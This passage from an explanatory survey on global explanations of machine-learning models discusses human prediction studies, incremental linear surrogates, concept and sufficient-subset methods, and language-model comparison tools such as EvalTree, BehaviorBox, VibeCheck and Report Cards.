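Guessing would give a score of 50 per cent. The difference between the top two groups could be due to chance, but when the overlap was 70 per cent or less, most people scored close to what guessing would give and nobody scored above 75 per cent. The overlap percentages measure where a heat map points, not how often a set of rules agrees with a model, so they can't be converted into fidelity.

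The experiment also shows that people can predict a model's output without knowing its logic. With fully correct explanations, 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80 per cent of the test cases correctly. Of those 23, 12 named the pattern the AI used, nine named a wrong one and two named none, although some may have found the pattern hard to put into words. People's sense of understanding was also unreliable. When the overlap was 70 per cent, 40 per cent of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

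### Learning one subspace as a change to another

People who have to remember an explanation for each of several subspaces can quickly run out of memory. Bo, Hao and Lim (2024), in *Incremental XAI*, therefore teach an explanation of the typical cases first and present the second subspace as adjustments to it. The explanation is a linear model,

T(x) = Σ (wᵣ + s(x) · dᵣ) xᵣ,

where s(x) is 1 for cases in the second subspace and 0 for the rest. The weights wᵣ apply to everyone, and the adjustments dᵣ only to the second subspace. A constant feature x₀ = 1 provides the starting amount. The method chooses the weights and adjustments to minimise

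Σ [T(x) − f(x)]² + λ Σ |dᵣ|,

so it makes an adjustment only if the gain in fidelity justifies another number to learn. To find the subspaces, it chooses the single split that leaves the smallest total error when each side has its own linear model. The larger side becomes the typical subspace.

In the main example, the black box is a random forest that predicts house prices in King County in the United States, and the split is at a living area of 2,500 square feet. For smaller houses, each extra 1,000 square feet adds $95,000 to the predicted price. For larger houses, an adjustment of $120,000 raises this to $215,000. Two separate linear models with four features each would contain ten numbers, while the incremental version contains five plus any nonzero adjustments.

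The adjustments show the difference between the two subspaces directly, whereas with MUSE readers have to work it out by comparing rules. However, the penalty pushes small differences to zero, so the subspaces may still differ slightly where no adjustment appears.

The table shows the average gap between each explanation and the forest, in thousands of dollars.

| Explanation | All houses | Smaller houses | Larger houses |
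|---|---|---|---|
| One linear model for all houses | 68 | 54 | 107 |
| Two separate linear models | 49 | 35 | 85 |
| One model with adjustments | 54 | 41 | 88 |
| LIME, a new model for each house | 32 | 27 | 47 |

Bo and colleagues then assigned 160 people to these four kinds of explanation. For each of 30 houses, participants first saw only the house's features and estimated both the explanation's output and the forest's. They then saw the explanation, estimated the forest's output again, and learned the true output. The experiment therefore combined a reading test with a prediction test.

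When they could not see the explanation, people who had learned the single linear model missed the forest's prediction by $270,000 on average, compared with $173,000 for the other three groups. For larger houses, both versions with two subspaces also led to better predictions than LIME. With the explanation visible, the errors were $145,000 for the single model and $66,000 for the others. But the page also showed the explanation's estimate, which people could copy, so the predictions they made without seeing the explanation are better evidence of understanding.

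Presenting the second subspace as adjustments brought a smaller benefit. It did not make predictions significantly more accurate than two separate models did, but it did save time. People who had learned the adjustments or the single model took 47 seconds per house, while the other two groups took 56. When participants tried to recall the numbers, the groups differed notably only on the starting amount. The group with adjustments remembered it better than the groups with LIME or a single model, but not significantly better than the group with two separate models.

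The experiment therefore supports dividing the data more strongly than it supports the incremental format. It covered one split, four features and one task, and every participant saw some kind of explanation. Another 336 people failed the screening questions, so the results apply to people who can handle this kind of arithmetic. Participants found all four explanations about equally helpful, although their predictions differed a lot between explanations.

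### Making better decisions

Being able to predict a model does not necessarily help people use it well. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) showed this in four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and people saw either its weights or only its output. All versions gave the same price for each apartment, so only the presentation differed. Most apartments were ordinary, but the last two in the first experiment had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model valued them far too highly.

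People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output, but they did not follow its advice more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have made their estimates more accurate. People who saw the weights of either model were less likely to correct that model's mistakes on the unusual apartments. Poor fidelity cannot explain this, because the weights were the model itself.

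A more likely reason is that the weights distracted people from the apartments. In the fourth experiment, the difference almost disappeared when a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual. In the third, people made their own estimate before they saw the model, and those who saw the weights corrected the model's mistakes better than people who saw them in the earlier experiments. A doctor might likewise do better to examine the patient before reading the rules for the patient's subspace.

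Explanations can also make decisions worse by leading people to trust a bad model, as when the law students accepted a biased bail model. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that global explanations improved understanding and kept people from trusting a model too much in some studies, but only added work in others. They tended to help when it was hard to see how the data led to the prediction, as in judging the risk of reoffending, and helped less when people could check a prediction by reading a text.

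How useful an explanation is also depends on the reader's purpose. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts assessed explanations of credit decisions with European data protection law in mind. Global plots of Shapley values did not help them understand the decisions, and one expert suspected that a plot was misleading. The experts wanted some reference to the customer's own case. Such a reference matters more to a rejected applicant than to an auditor studying how the model treats whole groups.

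### Asking about the difference itself

A direct test of a differential explanation would ask people where the model treats two groups differently and check their answers against the model.

For the depression network, researchers could show people pairs of patients who differ only in whether they exercise, and ask whether the network assigns both the same label. Running the network on both patients gives the right answer. In the invented data, exercise changes the label for patients who have insomnia but no earlier episode, but not for patients who have both insomnia and an earlier episode. The artificial pairs would have to be realistic.

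Pairs with the same label are as important as pairs with different labels, because an explanation can suggest differences that do not exist. Suppose half of the pairs differ, and a participant spots 90 per cent of the real differences but also reports a difference in 60 per cent of the other pairs. The participant is right about only 65 per cent of all pairs, but would score 90 per cent on a test that included only pairs that differ. Participants should also describe in their own words where the groups differ, since Baer and colleagues found that people can predict well and still name the wrong pattern. Researchers could check each description by running the network on new patients who fit it.

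Some existing studies come close to such a test. Participants who used AReS and GLOBE-CE to look for bias had to compare two groups, and the researchers knew how each model treated those groups, but every model in the AReS study was biased. Bo and colleagues asked separately for the weights for small houses and for large houses, but checked the answers against the explanation. The pump experts judged MAME's groups by their own experience, not against the network. The published example of a MUSE question is about a single patient, so a reader can answer it without comparing subspaces.

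A study of whether the explanation helps would need one group that sees the same patients and labels without it. Other groups could see an ordinary surrogate tree, or a separate explanation for each subspace. The groups would need to be larger than those in the MUSE studies. Baer and colleagues calculated that they needed about 50 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 percentage points in average accuracy.

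## Text, images and language models

The methods for tables, including MUSE, need features that a person can name, such as exercise or age. Suppose the depression network instead reads a message in which a patient describes the past month. Its inputs are now tokens, which are words or parts of words. A rule like "if token 14 is 'not', depressed" is useless, because position 14 holds something different in every message. Rules based on whether a word occurs are readable, but they ignore word order, so they can't distinguish "I sleep well and can't complain" from "I can't sleep well and complain". Pixels have the same problem as token positions, since the same pixel may show a cat's ear in one photograph and sky in the next.

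Language models add a second difficulty because their output is text too. Measuring an explanation's fidelity requires comparing outputs, and two answers can mean the same thing without sharing a word. Researchers therefore reduce each answer to something they can measure, such as whether it is correct, the probability the model assigns to a certain word, or which of two actions it recommends, and the explanation covers only what they chose to measure.

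### Concepts

A concept is a property that people recognise, such as stripes in a picture or hopelessness in a message. Concepts can turn the problem back into a table:

1. An analyst draws up a list of concepts.
2. People, or a second model, mark which concepts each input contains.
3. The analyst runs the black box on the original inputs and records its outputs.
4. A method for tables, such as MUSE, explains the outputs in terms of the marks.

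However, the black box does not receive the marks as input. If hopeless messages tend to be short and the network's predictions depend on length, a rule about hopelessness can have high fidelity and still give the wrong reason for the predictions, like the rule about sleeping pills in clinic A. A concept missing from the list cannot appear in the explanation.

TCAV (Kim et al., 2018) looks for the concept in the network's internal activations. It fits a linear classifier to separate the activations for images with stripes from those for other images. The classifier defines a direction, and the score is the share of, say, zebra images for which a small step in that direction raises the network's output for "zebra". This tests the network more directly but requires access to its internals, and someone still has to supply the concepts.

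### Fragments that are enough for a decision

No list of concepts is necessary in the method of Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*. Suppose the black box makes a decision whenever its output f(x) reaches a threshold τ. A sufficient input subset is a minimal set S of words or pixels for which

f(x_S) ≥ τ,

where x_S keeps the values in S and replaces everything else with average values. For a text, the search works as follows:

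1. Mask the word whose removal lowers the output least, and repeat until every word is masked.
2. Restore the words in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the output reaches τ. The restored words are the first subset.
3. Mask that subset permanently and search the remaining words for another, until what remains no longer reaches τ.

The search is greedy, so it may miss a smaller subset, but no single word can be dropped from the subsets it finds. It is also slow, as the first pass over a 784-pixel image takes about 307,000 runs of the model.

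Each subset explains one prediction. To get a global picture, Carter and colleagues clustered the subsets from many inputs. One of their networks predicted from a beer review whether the reviewer liked the aroma. Its clusters included tropical fruit ("grapefruit", "mango", "pineapple"), crème brûlée, and general praise. For a network that recognises handwritten digits, the fragments sufficient for a prediction of 4 formed eight clusters, one of which consisted of parallel slanted lines.

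Clustering the subsets from two networks together can also show how their logic differs. For the beer reviews, Carter and colleagues compared an LSTM, which reads a text word by word, with a convolutional network, which looks for short patterns of words. The two performed about equally well, but the words that were enough for one network to make its prediction were usually not enough for the other. The clusters "delicious" and "very nice" came only from the convolutional network, which apparently treats any praise as evidence of a good aroma.

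The fragments in these clusters are known to be sufficient only when the rest of the text is masked. A full review that mentions crème brûlée and then wet cardboard may get a low score. To turn a cluster into a rule, an analyst would have to collect all the reviews that contain the pattern and count how many the network labels positive. Masked reviews are also unlike anything the network saw in training, so its outputs for them may be erratic.

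### Weaknesses described in words

Another way to define a subspace is to describe it in a sentence. In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) trace this work to slice finding, the search for groups of inputs on which a model does badly. Early methods needed labels such as the source of each text. Later ones clustered learned representations of the inputs, mostly images. Current methods for language models usually have a second language model write the descriptions.

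Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, start with a set of test questions and a record of which ones the model answered correctly. Their method has four stages:

1. A language model describes the capability that each question requires, without mentioning the question's specific content.
2. An embedding model turns each description into a vector, so that similar descriptions lie close together.
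3. K-means divides the vectors into clusters, then divides each cluster again, and so on down to single questions.
4. Working upwards, a language model summarises the descriptions below each node in a sentence.

The method then calculates the model's accuracy at every node. On a set of mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1 per cent of questions about combinations and arrangements, but 49.1 per cent of those that required trigonometry to analyse geometric relationships.

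To list the weaknesses, the method moves down from the root and tests whether accuracy at each node is significantly below a threshold. It reports a node only if all its sufficiently large children are below the threshold too. For example, if a model does badly in algebra only because of abstract algebra, it should report abstract algebra rather than algebra as a whole.

Zeng and colleagues do not correct for the number of tests. If 200 nodes had a true accuracy exactly at the threshold, a test at the 5 per cent level could flag up to about ten of them by chance. But they check the descriptions on new questions, by having a language model find those that fit each description and measuring accuracy on them. They also invent results for an imaginary model with known weaknesses and check whether the method recovers them. In their experiments, the method found weaknesses more precisely and completely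 than earlier methods. Training a model on examples aimed at its weaknesses raised its accuracy in mathematics 2.5 times as much as training it on general mathematics examples.

The tree depends only on the questions, so it is the same for every model. A weakness that affects several subjects, such as trouble with long questions, would be spread thinly over many nodes and would not appear in any description.

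### Accuracy is not logic

A model can follow the same logic in two subspaces but be more accurate in one of them. For example, a program that adds numbers column by column but never carries has an accuracy of 100 per cent on sums that need no carrying, such as 23 + 45, and zero on all others. It applies the same rule to 27 + 45 and gets 62 instead of 72.

A model's logic can also differ between two subspaces where its accuracy is the same. For example, a language model might solve 80 per cent of algebra problems by working through them step by step, and 80 per cent of famous puzzles by recalling solutions it has memorised. A tree of accuracies would show no difference between the two groups.

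A developer can therefore use EvalTree to decide where to collect more training data, but not to find out what the model does instead of the correct method. An explanation of what the model does has to predict its wrong answers as well as its right ones. In the example of the sums, "the program never carries" predicts that the program will answer 62 for 27 + 45, whereas "the program does badly when it has to carry" predicts only that the answer will be wrong.

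### What two language models do differently

Several methods describe differences between two models, as Rida and colleagues did with decision rules. BehaviorBox, by Tjuatja and Neubig, looks for kinds of words that one language model predicts better than another. They ran pairs of models on about 80 million words from websites, books, code and other sources. For every word, they recorded the probability each model gave it and a third model's 768-number representation of the word in its context.

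The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder to rebuild each of these lists of 770 numbers from a set of 3,000 building blocks, using about 50 for an average word. They scaled up the two probabilities in each list to 70 per cent of the total magnitude, because otherwise the other 768 numbers would leave them with little influence. For each block, they collected up to 50 of the words that used it most. They kept the group if the median gap between the two models' probabilities was more than 0.1, or if one probability was typically more than 2.7 times the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named each group and checked the name in a second round, and the researchers corrected or discarded poor names.

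BehaviorBox produces a list of labelled groups, such as "were" in phrases like "if you were", or exclamation marks after emotional statements. These groups can show differences between models that don't appear in an average. The 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 predicts text much worse overall than the version without chat training, but it did better in 17 of the 26 groups that BehaviorBox found for the pair, many of them related to storytelling and common phrases.

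To test whether the differences carry over to text the models generate, Tjuatja and Neubig produced 500 texts with each of two models. They picked eight strings that appeared in the groups, such as tabs and commas, and tested whether the model that predicted a string better also wrote it more often. Six of the eight tests were significant. This is encouraging, but counting strings tests only part of a label. If the label is "tabs within prose", a model could write more tabs overall but no more of them in prose. The probabilities also partly determine which words enter a group, so the size of each gap needs to be checked on words that weren't used in the search.

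*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) compares the style of models' answers. GPT-4o reads pairs of answers to the same prompts and proposes scales on which they differ, such as formal to friendly. Two other language models then judge which answer in each pair is higher on each scale. Each judge sees every pair in both orders, and its verdict counts as a tie if it depends on the order. The method drops scales on which the judges hardly agree or the models hardly differ, then looks for new scales in the pairs whose answers it still cannot tell apart.

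On real conversations, the scales distinguished Llama 3's answers from GPT-4's in 80 per cent of cases and predicted people's preferred answer in 61 per cent. Guessing would score 50 per cent on both. Llama was friendlier and funnier, and GPT-4 commented more on ethics and limitations.

Dunlap and colleagues also compared VibeCheck's results with ten differences that people had found between ChatGPT's answers and human ones. VibeCheck recovered most of them, but missed that ChatGPT may make up facts and that it sticks to the literal question. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o missed these two because they are weaknesses of GPT models. A language model's explanation of another model may therefore leave out faults that the two share.

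### A written report and its baseline

*Report Cards* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) uses one language model to describe how another performs in a subject. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drafts a report from a few questions and the model's answers, then adds to it with each new batch, shortening it when it gets too long. The final report has about ten entries. One report on high-school physics describes Llama 3 as having a solid understanding of Newton's laws but misidentifying action-reaction pairs.

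In the main test, another language model received reports on two models, along with both models' answers to three new questions. It had to match the answers to the reports. Yang and colleagues compared this with a baseline that assigns the better set of answers to the model with the higher overall score.

| Topic | Report Cards | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| High-school mathematics | 75% | 72% |
| High-school physics | 73% | 70% |
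| High-school chemistry | 71% | 70% |
| High-school biology | 62% | 62% |
| Willingness to accept harmful changes | 74% | 56% |
| Preference for immediate reward | 80% | 60% |

In the school subjects, ten paragraphs of description add at most three percentage points over knowing which model is stronger. The reports add much more on the last two topics, which come from a set of questions about risky behaviour. On those questions, a model's overall score is a poor guide to how it answers.

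Yang and colleagues also had a language model choose the better of two models using only the reports on them, and the resulting ranking matched the models' true ranking well. Eighteen volunteers gave the reports average scores above 4 out of 5 for clarity, relevance and informativeness. None of these tests shows whether a particular entry is true. To test the entry on action and reaction, an analyst would write new questions on that topic and others on the rest of Newton's laws, then check whether Llama 3 fails mainly on the first kind. Readers could also use the report to predict the model's answers, as in the prediction tests with people.

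### One belief behind many decisions

A more demanding test is whether a short description of a language model predicts its behaviour in a new situation. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) examines the idea that a model acts as if it held a belief, meaning a single probability z that something is true.

They used 500 cases of each of three kinds: patients who may have chronic kidney disease, players who may be the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and social science experiments with two possible results. For each case, they sent the model 16 separate requests, three for the probability of the event and 13 for a decision. Many of the decisions were the same problem in different words. The model might be told to act if the probability is above 20 per cent, told that missing a real case is four times as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that wins four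 points if the event occurs and loses one if it doesn't. In all three, someone who maximises the expected result would use a threshold of 20 per cent.

If τ is this threshold, the description is

logit Pr(the model acts) = α + β [logit(z) − logit(τ)],

where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)). With α = 0 and β = 5, a model with a belief of 30 per cent acts 94 per cent of the time when the threshold is 20 per cent. With β = 1, it does so only 63 per cent of the time.

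Smolin and Wilder estimated z for new cases from some of the model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, these predictions explained about 60 to 90 per cent of the variance in the answers. They remained accurate when α and β were fitted on two of the three wordings, or two of the three kinds of cases, and tested on the third. Weaker models were less predictable and often required a higher probability to act when the decision was framed as a bet.

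For capable models, one formula can serve as a global explanation of how belief leads to action, at least for yes-or-no questions. It leaves out how the model gets from a patient's record to z, which is what the doctor asked about. The study makes that question easier to investigate because, in the best models, the probability the model states when asked contains over 90 per cent of the predictive value of all the answers together. An analyst could treat the stated probability as the output f(x) and search the patients' records for subspaces with GADGET or a similar method.

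However, the stated probability varies between runs. When two of the models reasoned about the same case several times, about half of the variation in their stated probabilities depended on which line of reasoning they produced, so an analyst would have to average several runs per patient.

### Predicting the rule from inside the model

A model's behaviour on ordinary inputs can be compatible with several rules. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to classify strings of parentheses. Two rules matched the training labels. One accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing parentheses. The other also requires proper nesting, so it accepts "(())" but rejects "))((". The training data contained no strings like "))((", on which the rules disagree.

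All 270 models were at least 99 per cent accurate on ordinary strings, so a surrogate that counts parentheses would have a fidelity of at least 99 per cent for each model on those strings. On the unseen strings, some models followed the counting rule, others followed the nesting rule, and a few single-layer models accepted any string that began with an opening parenthesis. Those few models cannot have relied on this shortcut for ordinary strings, because it would have mislabelled half of the incorrect ones. Their logic therefore differed between ordinary and unseen strings, and testing only ordinary strings would not have revealed the difference.

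Li and colleagues examined the models' attention, the weights that control how much each position in a string contributes to the calculation. In some models, one part of the network systematically weighted positions differently where more parentheses had closed than opened. Models that did this on ordinary strings usually followed the nesting rule on the unseen ones. A similar pattern predicted how 79 other models would turn English statements into questions.

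The pattern did not always help to produce the behaviour it predicted. When the researchers made the attention uniform, models with one version of the pattern followed the nesting rule less, but models with another version followed it more. A pattern inside a network can therefore reliably predict which rule the network follows without being part of the mechanism.

The study strengthens the case against relying on a global explanation's fidelity to the model on familiar inputs, and it offers a remedy when the model's internals are available. But the researchers learned what the internal pattern meant from many small models whose behaviour on the unseen strings they could check. Anyone who already has such strings can run the black box on them. Internal signs would be most useful when nobody knows which unusual inputs to try, a situation the study does not cover.

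### Rules that a model states about itself

Researchers can also ask a language model to explain its own logic. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 twenty small tasks, each with 60 labelled points on a plane. The model had to label new points without tools and state the rule it had used. They then drew the boundary the rule implied.

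| Predictions fit the data | Stated rule fits the data | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 6 |
| yes | no | 4 |
| no | no | 10 |

The researchers judged by eye how well the predictions and the stated rule each matched the true pattern, but they did not compare the two with each other. The table therefore measures accuracy rather than fidelity. The rule and the predictions must roughly agree in the first six tasks and differ in the next four. In the last ten, the predictions may follow a wrong stated rule or depart from the stated rule. The rule could thus describe the predictions in anything from 6 to 16 of the 20 tasks. Applying each stated rule to the new points and counting how often it gives the model's own label would measure fidelity. Until that is done, a model's account of itself is only a candidate explanation, and the four tasks in the middle row show that it can be wrong even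 when the predictions are good.

Garnelo and Czarnecki also looked for a standard method that makes the same predictions as Claude. On two-column data, a Gaussian process, which gives nearby points similar labels, agreed with Claude on 91.6 per cent of points, and copying the label of the nearest known point agreed on 91.0 per cent. On a set of mostly real tables, usually with more columns, the best of 252 models agreed with Claude on only 64.8 per cent. Saying that Claude labels points like their neighbours therefore describes its behaviour well on two columns but poorly on wider tables, so an explanation tested only on small problems may not extend to larger ones.

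However, the 252 models learned from the same true labels that Claude saw. A surrogate tree trained on Claude's predictions might match those predictions better, but the study did not try one.
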